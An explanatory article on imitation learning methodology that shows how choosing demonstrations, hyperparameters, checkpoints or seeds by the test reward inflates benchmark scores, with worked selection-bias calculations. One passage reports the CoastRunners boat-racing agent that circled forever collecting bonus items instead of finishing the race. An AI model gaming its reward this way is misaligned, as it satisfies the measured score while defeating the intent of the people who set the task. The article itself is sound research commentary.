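# Selecting demonstrations and settings by test reward in imitation learning, and how it inflates reported results

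## What does imitation learning learn from, and how is it scored?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns a task from recorded examples of an expert doing it. In reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that the environment returns after each action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines imitation learning by the absence of this reward signal. Yet researchers usually score the finished agent on a simulated task that has a reward function, and *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) says it is common practice to choose the agent's settings using that same reward.

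### A simulated walking robot

Walker2D is a simulated robot with a torso and two legs. It moves in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. At each step, the simulator outputs a state of 17 numbers and takes in an action of six numbers between −1 and 1, according to the documentation of Gym's *Walker2D*. The state describes the positions and velocities of the robot's parts. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the current version of the software, lists the six action values as torques at the thigh, leg and foot joints. Each step covers 0.008 seconds, so a full run of 1,000 steps simulates eight seconds of walking.

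A demonstration is one recorded run of the task by an expert, stored as a sequence of states and actions. Hussenot and colleagues trained their walkers on 11 demonstrations, which contained at most 11,000 state-action pairs, or about a minute and a half of walking. Their expert was another program that had learned to walk by reinforcement learning on the simulator's own reward. Training on the demonstrations produces a policy, a rule that maps the 17 numbers to the six torques. A rollout is one run of the trained policy in the simulator.

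The simulator also computes a reward at every step. Gym builds it from three terms:

reward = fixed amount for staying upright + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the six squared torques)

A walker moving at two metres per second earns 2 points a step from the middle term, while running all six joints at full torque subtracts only 0.006. The return is the sum of these rewards over one rollout. By default, the simulator ends the run once the torso tilts more than about one radian from upright (Farama Foundation documentation), so a walker that falls at step 100 misses the rewards from the remaining 900 steps.

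### Behavioural cloning and adversarial imitation

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as supervised prediction. The training program feeds each recorded state to the policy, compares the six torques it outputs with the six the expert applied, and adjusts the policy to reduce the difference. For continuous actions like torques, a standard loss is the mean squared error, (1/N) Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖², where π(sᵢ) is the policy's action in recorded state sᵢ, aᵢ is the expert's, and N is the number of pairs. When the agent picks from a short list of actions, the most basic loss is the fraction of steps on which its choice differs from the expert's (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*). The method needs only the recordings, so the simulator doesn't have to run during training.

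Adversarial imitation runs the agent in the simulator but replaces the simulator's reward with one computed from a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator receives state-action pairs from the demonstrations and from the agent's rollouts, and learns to output 1 for the expert's pairs and 0 for the agent's. Its output D can therefore serve as the probability that a pair came from the expert (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this training step in detail). *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) gives −ln(1 − D) as an example of a reward based on D. With this formula, a step with D = 0.1 gives a reward of about 0.11, and a step with D = 0.9 gives 2.30. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to take steps that the discriminator scores highly, the discriminator trains again on the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.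 By the criterion in *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024), the policy is good enough once the discriminator can no longer tell the agent's pairs from the expert's.

### Why imitate, if the simulator has a reward?

The walker can be trained without imitation, since reinforcement learning on its known reward produced the expert in the first place. Imitation learning exists for tasks where nobody can write down the reward function, such as driving a car or holding a conversation. Trying to write one anyway can go badly wrong. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on the score of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which ended up circling forever to collect bonus items, raising its score without finishing the race. The paper explains that such failures happen because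 the reward defines the best behaviour in every situation that could arise, including those its designer never thought about. Providing a demonstration is easier for the designer, who only has to show the task.

Their competition used tasks of this kind. One asked for an agent that builds a waterfall in the video game Minecraft and takes a scenic picture of it. There is no formula for scoring a scenic picture, so the organisers planned to show human judges pairs of videos and ask which agent had done better. They conceded that other judges might not give exactly the same verdicts. Judging is also slow, as is testing on physical machines, because someone has to spend minutes attending to each rollout and reset the machine by hand. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, analysed 930 rollouts on a real robot arm, a large number for one person. Hussenot and colleagues,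 working in simulators, ran half a million rollouts for each combination of method and task, by training 500 agents and measuring each one 20 times over 50 rollouts.

That difference explains why imitation learning benchmarks have a reward function even though the method is for tasks without one. A simulator with a known reward gives scores that are easy to compute and that other labs can reproduce. Researchers hide the reward from the agent during training, then use it to score the trained agent. The test reward is the reward function or success check that produces this final score.

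Scoring imitation by test reward has a known weakness even when no one uses that reward to select demonstrations or settings. Shah and colleagues point to an experiment on Hopper, a task similar to the walker but with one leg, in which an agent received the same reward at every step and still reached about a third of the expert's return. It could earn that much just by staying upright longer. So part of an imitation score can come from the design of the environment rather than from the demonstrations.

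### Training, validation and test data

In ordinary supervised learning, researchers divide their data into training, validation and test sets. To build a program that names the animal in a photograph, they fit several versions with different settings to the training photographs and keep the one that is most accurate on the validation photographs. They use the test photographs once, at the end, to estimate that version's accuracy on photographs that played no part in fitting or choosing it. Validation accuracy can guide this choice because it is the same measurement as test accuracy on the same kind of data, and a mistake on one photograph does not change the next.

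The obvious counterpart in imitation learning is to set some demonstrations aside and measure how far the policy's actions on them are from the expert's. Hussenot and colleagues held back five walker demonstrations for this purpose. But the walker's final score comes from rollouts, where the policy's own actions determine which states it reaches next.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put numbers on this problem, which goes by the name of compounding error. Let the policy make a mistake on a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits, and let a rollout last T steps. If mistakes had no consequences, a rollout would contain Tε of them on average. But one wrong torque can tip the torso into a posture that appears in no demonstration. The policy has learned nothing about such postures and may go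 on making mistakes until the run ends. A first mistake can come at any of T steps and spoil up to T steps in all, so the expected total can grow with T²ε. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, the bound reads

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J(π) is the expected total cost of the policy and J(π*) that of the expert. Take a walker with T = 1,000 and one mistake in 10,000 expert states. Without consequences, that is 0.1 mistakes per rollout. If every step after the first mistake is also a mistake, the average is about 48, and the bound allows for 100.

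Ross and colleagues' remedy was to let the learner act and have the expert supply the correct action in the states the learner reached. This requires an expert who is available during training, and it helps when the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. In the worst case it has no benefit, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020).

Researchers disagree about how much errors compound in practice. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that compounding can be worse than quadratic for continuous actions like the walker's torques. In some stable systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in execution that are exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than its errors on the expert's data. On one system they built to be hard, every learned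 policy ended up further off course than a controller that did nothing. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that generate actions by a diffusion process, were less affected. Foster and colleagues reach the more optimistic conclusion that the number of demonstrations required need not grow with the length of the task if training uses the logarithmic loss, the total reward stays within a fixed range and the policy class contains the expert. Their experiments included Walker2D, and the shortfall from the expert did not grow as they lengthened the runs.

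Even on the optimistic view, the policy with the lower error on held-out demonstrations is not necessarily the better one. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) reports that on a task called Square, the best policy succeeded in 80.7% of rollouts, while the policy with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 2.7%. On a second task, Transport, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. The best policies were chosen by their measured success, so luck may explain some of the difference, but it could hardly explain 78 percentage points. Validation loss was lowest early in training, success peaked much later, and adding validation data did not help.

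Cowling found the same kind of reversal on the physical arm. Among policies trained on 200 demonstrations, the type with the lowest held-out error was also the least successful. It succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts across all amounts of training data, and usually the arm never left its resting position. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal that failure, because the person moved the arm in every one. This result comes from one task on one cheap arm, and the error measure covered a longer stretch of future actions for some policies than for others, which makes their errors harder to compare. For one type of policy, the error did predict success well among the rollouts in which the arm started moving. *RACE* (2026) identifies another reason why an average error misleads. The error penalises every departure from the expert's action, whether or not the policy could recover from it, so training can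 lower the loss by reducing harmless departures without producing more successes.

### What somebody has to choose

All this would matter less if training produced a single policy. It produces thousands, and somebody has to decide which one to keep.

Researchers first choose which demonstrations to train on. Some may be clumsy or may contradict the others, and even a set of 11 has 2,047 non-empty subsets. The simplest way to judge one demonstration is to retrain without it and see what changes. Researchers also choose hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. Hussenot and colleagues drew 100 combinations of hyperparameters for each method and ran each combination with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. They evaluated each run at 20 points, each of which yields a checkpoint, a copy of the policy at that moment.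 That makes 10,000 candidate policies per method, even before varying the demonstrations.

The choice of training seed affected how well policies performed on Cowling's arm. Four policies of one type, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds, were given ten rollouts each and got the arm moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of them, although their held-out errors differed by about 1%.

Each of these choices requires a selection signal, a measurement that ranks the candidates. Anyone can measure held-out action error, but it often ranks them badly. Other substitutes that need no reward have had mixed results. In a simulator, it is far more convenient to run the candidates and measure how well they do. *Distilling Motion Planner Augmented Policies into Visual Control Policies for Robot Manipulation* (2021) describes doing this for behavioural cloning on a simulated assembly task, with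 30 rollouts after each of 140 passes through the training data and selection of the earliest checkpoint with a perfect success rate. The stated reason is that lower error on held-out data did not reliably give the best success rate. But someone who uses imitation because the task has no reward function has no such score, so it is unclear what a benchmark result means when the test reward was the selection signal.

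## What happens when the test reward decides which demonstrations to remove?

An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. A researcher has 30 demonstrations of the simulated walker, and a policy trained on all of them earns an average return of 3,000. She suspects that some demonstrations do more harm than good, so she retrains 30 times, leaving out a different demonstration each time, and scores every policy with the simulator's reward. The policy trained without demonstration 17 earns the highest return, 3,440. She reports this as the result of her imitation learning method, a gain of about 15% over the baseline.

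Training on less data could plausibly help. In the simulated robot tasks of *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), success often did not rise steadily with the number of demonstrations and sometimes fell, which the paper links to the greater variability of larger datasets. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) note in *CUPID* that a demonstration can harm the policy even if the expert completed the task in it. Some of the 15% would still be luck, because she kept the highest of 30 noisy scores, but we will assume for now that part of the gain is real.

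### Where the reward enters

Written out in full, her procedure has six steps.

1. Train a policy on all 30 demonstrations. (No reward.)
2. Run this policy for 50 rollouts and average the returns, which gives 3,000. (Reward, to score the baseline.)
3. For each demonstration in turn, train a new policy on the other 29 with the same settings. (No reward.)
4. Run each of the 30 new policies for 50 rollouts and average the returns. (Reward, to score the candidates.)
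5. Keep the policy with the highest average and discard the other 29. (Reward, to make a choice.)
6. Report that highest average, 3,440, as the result of the method. (Reward, in the same measurement that made the choice.)

Scoring a finished policy by the test reward is normal practice. The problem starts at step 5. If the researcher had chosen demonstration 17 at random, trained on the other 29 and scored that one policy, the reward would only have measured her result. In the procedure above, she also used it to choose her training data.

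Agia and colleagues write the general problem, removing the best set of k demonstrations from a dataset D, as an optimisation:

S* = arg max J(π_θ) over all sets S of k demonstrations, where θ minimises the imitation loss on D without S

Here J(π_θ) is the expected return of the policy with parameters θ. The researcher searched for a solution with k = 1, estimating J from average returns. The inner minimisation is ordinary imitation learning and needs only the recordings, but the outer maximisation needs J, and therefore the reward.

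### The same demonstrations without a reward function

A user with the same 30 recordings might have no reward function. This is hypothetical for the walker, whose simulator comes with one, but normal for a task like building a scenic waterfall. Training needs only the recordings, so the user can complete steps 1 and 3 and end up with the same 31 policies. The user can also run them, but the rollouts produce states and actions without returns, so the user can't compute the averages in step 4 or pick the highest one in step 5. One of the 31 is the policy trained without demonstration 17, but the user has no way of knowing that it is the one to keep.

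The researcher could rank the policies by their action error on held-out demonstrations, but Cowling's measurements on the robot arm suggest that this would help little. Held-out error there mostly tracked the number of training demonstrations, with correlations between −0.95 and −0.99 with its logarithm. All 30 candidates here were trained on 29 demonstrations, so that relationship can't help rank them. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations with different seeds, the correlation between held-out error and success ranged from −0.22 to +0.28 across five types of policy, and none of these values was distinguishable from zero. The comparison isn't exact, because the researcher's policies differ in one demonstration as well as by chance. But any two of them share 28 of their 29 demonstrations, so the differences between them may be similarly small.

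Cowling also gives a real case where editing the demonstrations helped a great deal but the offline scores did not show it. The recordings began with an idle stretch before the person first moved the arm. Cutting this stretch raised the success of one type of policy from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70. The policies trained on the shortened recordings scored slightly worse on held-out data, but the two held-out sets contained different frames, so the scores are not directly comparable.

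A faster way of computing each demonstration's effect wouldn't help the user either. Agia and colleagues estimate this effect without retraining the policy. They calculate how strongly each demonstration pushed the policy towards the actions it took in a rollout, then multiply by the rollout's return, which is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed rollouts gets a low score. Without the returns, the user could still calculate which demonstrations led to which actions, but not whether those actions were any good.

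The remaining option is to have people watch the rollouts. Shah and colleagues put the cost of human judging in their Minecraft competition at about $100 per submission of four agents, so they planned to pay for it only once, at the end. A user who hires judges for all 31 policies is paying for a selection signal, and any description of the method should include that cost.

### What the reported number claims

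The objection to the researcher's result can be set out as an argument.

1. The paper claims that its method earns a return of 3,440 from demonstrations alone.
2. The researcher used the test reward to select the policy that earned 3,440.
3. Someone who has only the demonstrations could not have made that selection.
4. Therefore 3,440 does not measure what the method earns from demonstrations alone.

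The conclusion holds even if her arithmetic is right and her result was not luck. Suppose she runs the selected policy for another 10,000 rollouts and the average is again 3,440. A user without the reward would still not know to remove demonstration 17, so they can expect her recipe to give them 3,000, the result of training on all the demonstrations.

She could avoid this conclusion by changing her claim to "Our method earns 3,440 from 30 demonstrations and 1,500 scored rollouts of candidate policies," which might well be true. But that method would be for people who have a reward function, so readers would want to compare it with other methods that use one.

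Hussenot and colleagues argue that if the reward were known, it could be used to train the agent directly, and imitation would not be necessary. With 31 policies, 50 rollouts each and up to 1,000 steps per rollout, the researcher collected rewards for as many as 1.55 million steps. For comparison, Hussenot and colleagues trained their adversarial imitators for one million steps. The researcher could have used her steps for reinforcement learning with the true reward, and used the demonstrations to give it a head start. Hussenot and colleagues call this setting reinforcement learning with demonstrations.

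The simulated basketball task in *OneDemo* (2026) illustrates the difference between choosing demonstrations and training on success. Each policy started from just one of four demonstrations, and the average success rate ranged from 3.2% to 97.6% depending on which one. The choice mattered far less after a stage of reinforcement learning, which let the agent learn from the outcome. The gap between the best and worst demonstration shrank from 94.4 percentage points to 14.4, and the demonstration that had led to 3.2% now led to 98.0%. The figures after reinforcement learning are for the best checkpoint, so they too include some selection by measured success.

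This point is weaker when measurements of success are scarce. Someone using a physical robot arm may only be able to run ten rollouts per policy, each scored as a success or failure. That can be enough to choose between two policies, but it is far too little to train one from scratch. The four-step argument above still applies, because its only premise is that the selection used information omitted from the claim.

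One might reply that the selection used very little information. Choosing one policy out of 30 brings in at most log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits from the reward, or about as much as the answers to five yes-or-no questions. Reinforcement learning receives a number at every step. But a few bits can matter a lot. Picking the best of the four basketball demonstrations takes only two, and it separates near-certain failure from near-certain success. (One demonstration out of 30 would normally have a much smaller effect than one that is the entire dataset.)

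The effects of repeated selections also add up. *Evolutionary Selective Imitation* (2020) describes an algorithm built on this principle. The algorithm starts with a small set of state-action pairs from a random run of the task. It alters the set, trains a policy to imitate the altered set, and runs the policy. If the total reward beats the best so far, the altered set becomes the starting point for further changes. Every policy in this loop learns by imitation, but there is no expert, so the comparison of rewards is what steers the data towards good behaviour. The researcher's procedure resembles a single round of this search but starts with much better data.

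### Hyperparameters, checkpoints and seeds

Few researchers would delete demonstrations this way. It looks too much like tampering with the data. But the six steps hardly change if she keeps all 30 demonstrations and varies something else. Let C be any set of candidates and π_c the policy that candidate c produces. The procedure is then

c* = arg max J(π_c) over all c in C, and the paper reports J(π_c*)

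In the leave-one-out example, C contains 30 reduced datasets. It could instead contain 100 combinations of hyperparameters. With early stopping, which means keeping a checkpoint from before the end of training, C might contain 20 checkpoints from one training run. If she trains with five seeds and reports only the best, C contains those five seeds. In each case, a user without the reward can produce all the candidate policies but has no score to rank them by.

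*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* describes a search that combines these choices. For each combination of hyperparameters, the experimenters evaluated the policy at ten points during training, with ten rollouts at each. They then used a search program to find the combination that maximised the highest of the ten average rewards. The experimenters thus used reward to choose both the best point within each run and the best run. The paper reports that for the methods based on behavioural cloning, other combinations performed about as well as the chosen ones, so the choice of hyperparameters probably mattered less for those methods.

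Rohin Shah, the lead organiser of the Minecraft competition, wrote in issue 155 of his Alignment Newsletter that researchers might be overestimating algorithms that learn from human feedback, including imitation learning, because they tune hyperparameters on the true reward function. He compared this to tuning language models' prompts on large sets of examples and then describing the models as learning from a few. He did not estimate how large the effect might be.

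The competition was meant to make such tuning much harder, since its tasks have no reward function. Its rules also barred participants from extracting information from the game's internals. For example, a team could not read out whether the agent was standing in a village and turn that into a training reward, even if the finished agent worked from the screen image alone. This was the only restriction on how participants could build their agents. Shah and colleagues justified it by saying that people with real applications usually have no perfect simulator to extract information from.

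### Do rankings survive if everyone tunes the same way?

Researchers often care less about the score of 3,440 than about whether their method beats another. One argument is that if every paper selects by test reward, every score is inflated and the ranking of methods stays the same.

This would be true if selection raised every score by a similar amount. Suppose method A earns about 3,000 with typical settings and 3,100 with its best ones, while method B earns 2,500 and 3,400. Selection by test reward puts B ahead by 300, but a user who has to pick settings blindly would usually do better with A, by about 500.

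Something similar happens in published results. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) studies offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded runs that include the rewards. Behavioural cloning is often used as a comparison in this field. The paper uses existing results on Hopper, which is similar to the walker but has one leg, to estimate the expected return of the best of B policies chosen at random. This is E[max(V₁, …, V_B)], where V₁ to V_B are the policies' returns. The table compares behavioural cloning with conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline reinforcement learning algorithm.

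| Policies tried | Behavioural cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 |
| 2 | 2,057 | 1,954 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 |
| 4 | not available | 2,161 |
| 8 | not available | 2,391 |
| 30 | not available | 2,832 |

If a paper reported only the best policy of each method, CQL would lead by 30%. With one, two or three tries, behavioural cloning is ahead. CQL's figure grows by 60% between one try and thirty, without any change to the algorithm. The comparison is also uneven because the original experiments covered only three settings for behavioural cloning and thirty for CQL, so these data don't show how behavioural cloning would have performed with thirty tries. In Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's own experiments in energy management, finance and industrial control, which used the same number of settings for each method, behavioural cloning was again competitive when only a few policies could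 be tried.

Equal budgets do not fully solve the problem, because the ranking can depend on the budget's size. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained ten imitation and offline reinforcement learning algorithms on 114 datasets, with about 200 settings for most pairs of algorithm and dataset. On tasks with continuous actions, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking of the algorithms took more settings to stabilize. Tuning also reversed the order that two well-known offline algorithms had under the settings recommended in their papers. Differences between settings exceeded differences between seeds in 92% of the 731 pairs they examined, and in 83% after they removed outlying settings.

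A paper may report small error bars across five seeds for its chosen settings, but those error bars do not include the variation between these settings and the ones that were tried and dropped.

Methods with more settings to adjust may also benefit more from tuning. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, tested several versions of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, that differ in how they normalise their inputs or other quantities. They concluded that some reported improvements may come from a greater reliance on tuning. They studied ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is available to the user. The same reliance would be a bigger drawback in imitation learning, because the user has no reward to tune with. Hussenot and colleagues recommend comparing imitation methods on their sensitivity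 to hyperparameters as well as on their best scores.

Selection by test reward will not change the order of two methods if one beats the other by more than tuning could plausibly add, or if tuning helps both about equally. But a table of best scores is not enough to check either condition.

### Could a user copy the chosen settings?

A learning rate selected by reward on one task is easy to reuse on another. If a researcher finds that 0.0003 works best on the walker, she can report it, and someone whose task has no reward function can try it there. Hussenot and colleagues consider this kind of transfer a legitimate way to choose hyperparameters in imitation learning. The Minecraft competition also allowed it, since participants could develop their algorithms in related environments that provide a reward.

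This defence does not extend to deleting a demonstration, because "remove number 17" applies only to one particular set of recordings. Another user's demonstration 17 shows a different run, perhaps of a different robot, and there is no reason to remove it. A lucky seed has the same problem. Even a stopping time, which seems more portable, almost always gave worse results than not stopping early when Hussenot and colleagues transferred it from other tasks.

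A rule for removing demonstrations could transfer to other tasks. The researcher might watch demonstration 17, notice that the expert stumbles halfway through, and propose removing every demonstration with a stumble. Anyone can apply that rule without a reward, just as they can cut the idle stretch from the start of a recording. To test the rule, she would have to apply it to new demonstrations of other tasks and report those scores, whether or not they improved. Her score of 3,440 would have led her to propose the rule, so it could not also count as evidence that the rule works.

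Likewise, a learning rate that could transfer to other tasks may not do so. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined the learning rate, or step size, of DQN, an algorithm for tasks with a short list of actions. When tuned separately for each environment, the best values varied widely, and some values that did well in one environment did badly in another. Omi and colleagues found that most algorithms depend mainly on one to three hyperparameters, but which ones often changed from dataset to dataset. So a paper that tunes separately on each benchmark task and reports scores on those same tasks has not shown that its settings transfer. To show that, it would need scores from tasks that were not used for tuning.

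### Isn't the selected policy simply better?

Suppose the researcher checks her selected policy on fresh rollouts and it earns 3,300, less than the 3,440 she reported but still 10% above the baseline. She could fairly say that the improvement is real, that demonstration 17 was making the policy worse, and that she now has a better walker.

She may well be right on this task, but her paper was about a method, and a better policy is not the same as a better method. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes defining a method as an algorithm together with a range for each hyperparameter that stays fixed across datasets. The definition was written for offline reinforcement learning, but it also applies to imitation learning. "Behavioural cloning on all the demonstrations, with a learning rate from this range" is a method that anyone can apply to a new task, whereas "the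 policy trained without demonstration 17" is the product of one search. The search itself can also count as a method, but it needs the test reward as an input, so a user who doesn't have the test reward cannot run it.

The answer would be different if someone needed this particular walker. An engineer who has to make one robot do one job, and who can see whether it succeeds, has good reason to remove demonstrations that cause failures, which is what the data curation method in *CUPID* is for. But hardly anyone needs a simulated walker for its own sake. Researchers train it to learn how a method would do on tasks where nobody can compute a return, and on those tasks they couldn't gain the extra 300 points because they would have no return to tell them which demonstrations to remove.

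## How much of the measured gain is chance?

Two policies trained on the same 29 demonstrations would earn different returns even if only the random seed changed. The 30 scores in the researcher's search would therefore have differed even if every demonstration were equally useful, and she kept the highest score. How much of her gain of 440 is luck depends on how much scores vary by chance and how much the effects of removing each demonstration really differ.

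### The highest of 30 noisy scores

Write the score of the policy trained without demonstration i as

score_i = 3,000 + t_i + e_i

Here t_i is the true effect of removing demonstration i, the average change in return over infinitely many training runs and rollouts. The noise e_i is the chance deviation from t_i in one run. We assume the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 200, about 7% of the baseline return of 3,000, which we treat as exact.

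Suppose that no removal has any effect, so every t_i is zero. Any single score is then as likely to fall below 3,000 as above it, but the highest of 30 will almost certainly be above. On average it exceeds 3,000 by 200 × m₃₀, where m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution:

m_n = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

In this integral, φ(x) is the density of one draw at x, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that the other n − 1 draws all fall below it. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general version, which also covers the second-highest draw and lower ranks. Chen and Tyler (1999) approximate the integral with Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/n)), which fits in a spreadsheet cell. For n = 30, the approximation gives 2.03 and the integral gives 2.04.

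| Options tried | Expected maximum m_n | Apparent gain if no option has any effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 233 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 308 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 409 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 502 |

Thirty useless removals therefore produce an apparent improvement of about 409, or 14%. Testing each removal for statistical significance helps only if the test accounts for the number of tries. If each useless removal has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of the 30 passes is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

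This upward error is selection bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) described the same effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. When someone estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate, its true value tends to be lower than that estimate, even if each estimate was unbiased before the choice.

### When some removals really help

If the true effects also vary, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 80, the scores spread around 3,000 with a standard deviation of √(80² + 200²) ≈ 215. The highest score then exceeds 3,000 by 2.04 × 215 ≈ 440 on average, which is the gain the researcher reported.

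With normal effects and normal noise, the expected true effect is a fixed share of the observed gain:

E[t_i | score_i] = (score_i − 3,000) × 80² / (80² + 200²)

The real share of the measured gain is 14%. This share applies to the winner as well, because the researcher chose the winner by its score alone. So about 61 points of the 440-point gain are real and the other 379 are luck.

She can reduce the noise by training 25 times without each demonstration and averaging the scores. The standard deviation of the noise falls from 200 to 200/√25 = 40, and the real share rises to 80%. With K runs for each of n options, true effects of standard deviation σ_t and noise of standard deviation σ_e, the general formulas are

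apparent gain = m_n √(σ_t² + σ_e²/K)

real gain = m_n σ_t² / √(σ_t² + σ_e²/K)

| Case | Apparent gain | Real part | Chance part |
|---|---|---|---|
| No true effects, one run each | 409 | 0 | 409 |
| True effects, one run each | 440 | 61 | 379 |
| True effects, 25 runs each | 183 | 146 | 37 |

The more careful search gives a measured gain less than half as large, but the real gain from the removal it selects is more than twice as large. Even with perfect measurement, the real gain would be only 163 (2.04 × 80).

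A researcher can estimate the real share of a gain from her own data. Training repeatedly on one dataset gives an estimate of the noise variance, and subtracting this from the variance of the 30 scores gives an estimate of the variance of the true effects. She can then multiply each observed gain by its estimated real share. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment of this kind and note that it may change the recommendation. Suppose one removal gains 300 in a single run and another gains 100 averaged over 25 runs. If the real shares are about 14% and 80%, the expected true gains are about 41 and 80, so the second removal is the better choice. The adjustment matters less when the options differ a lot. In Smith and Winkler's simulations, the expected disappointment fell as the true values moved further apart, and this still held after a 2007 correction replaced some faulty results.

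### What fresh runs can and cannot fix

The researcher could get an unbiased estimate for her original choice by retraining without demonstration 17, using new seeds, and reporting only the new scores. The luck in the old scores would not carry over, so she should expect an average of about 3,061. However, she would need about 43 new trainings for such a small gain, 61 points, to equal two standard errors. If she also had to measure the baseline, she would need about twice as many trainings for each of the two averages.

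In the case with 25 runs each, about 146 of the 183 points gained would remain in fresh runs. But finding that gain required training 750 policies and scoring each by the reward over 50 rollouts, for a total of 37,500 rollouts and up to 37.5 million rewarded steps. In a realistic setting, a user has no reward to select with and so couldn't find this gain. Picking a removal at random would gain nothing on average, since the true effects average zero.

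### Why more rollouts of one policy are not enough

The noise of 200 has two sources. Rollouts of the same policy differ because the walker starts each one in a slightly different state. Trainings on the same data differ because the seed changes the initial weights of the network and the order in which it sees the examples. If she trains K policies and runs each for R rollouts, the variance of the overall average is

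σ_train²/K + σ_rollout²/(K × R)

Running more rollouts per policy reduces only the noise from rollouts, not the variation between trainings. Suppose the standard deviation is 600 between single rollouts and 181 between trainings. One training with 50 rollouts then has a noise of √(181² + 600²/50) ≈ 200, as in the example. If she runs 1,250 rollouts per demonstration, all on one policy, the noise falls only to 182, and the real part of the winner's gain rises from 61 to 66. If she divides the same rollouts among 25 trainings, the noise falls to 40 and the real part rises to 146.

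A policy trained with a lucky seed does walk better, and 10,000 more rollouts would confirm that, but they would not show that removing demonstration 17 caused the improvement. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how much policies can differ when only the seed changes. On a task of inserting a peg into a hole, some policies learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but required timing that was likely to fail on a physical robot. More simulated rollouts of such a policy could not show that the habit came from the training method rather than the seed.

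*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) expresses the distinction as an integral over the weights w of the trained policy:

p(success | dataset) = ∫ p_eval(success | w) p_train(w | dataset) dw

The study ran 50 real-world rollouts per task, policy and condition. Its confidence intervals cover the uncertainty in p_eval but not the randomness of training. The paper acknowledges this limitation and says that including training randomness would be very expensive. Even when the error bars for one policy are narrow, training with another seed could therefore give a very different result.

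### How large is the noise in practice?

When each rollout counts only as a success or a failure, the number of trials determines the rollout noise. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, the 95% interval for a success rate near 50% is about ±30 percentage points with ten trials and about ±10 with 100. If ten policies each succeed exactly half the time, and someone gives each of them ten rollouts and keeps the best, that policy's expected score in those rollouts is about 7.4 out of 10.

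Tests on physical robots give similar figures. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) tested twelve pairs of runs, with each pair using the same checkpoint and the same ten ball placements. The two scores in a pair differed by an average of two successes out of ten, and 40 of the 120 placements changed outcome. If the outcomes had been drawn independently at each pair's average success rate, about 44 would have changed, so the first result on a placement did little to predict the second. Cowling estimates that two blocks of ten rollouts must differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

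Cowling also tried one way of fine-tuning a large pretrained policy, and adopted it for the rest of the study after the trial policy succeeded in 9 of 10 rollouts. A second policy, trained the same way on the same data, succeeded in 6 of 10, then in 8 of 10 when tested again. Differences this small may be noise, but selection bias tends to produce a high first score followed by lower ones. Cowling left the trial policy out of the main comparison.

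Training noise is harder to summarise because it varies so much between methods. For two of Cowling's four types of policy, differences between seeds were hard to distinguish from rollout noise, though the tests could have missed modest effects. For Diffusion Policy, scores varied about three times as much as independent draws would. With 100 demonstrations, one seed succeeded in 6 of 10 rollouts and another in none, then none again when Cowling repeated the test. With 200 demonstrations, the seed that had failed succeeded in 7 of 10 rollouts but only 2 when retested six days later, so testing noise was large there too.

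Simulators allow many more trials. *WorldToken* (2026) evaluated each of 50 robot policies three times, using the same 1,150 episodes and random seeds each time. A policy's highest and lowest success rates differed by a median of 1.4 percentage points and by at most 4.1. When two policies differed only in training seed, their success rates typically differed by 1.7% of the pair's average, but one pair differed by 25%. Someone who keeps the best of many policies is especially likely to select such outliers.

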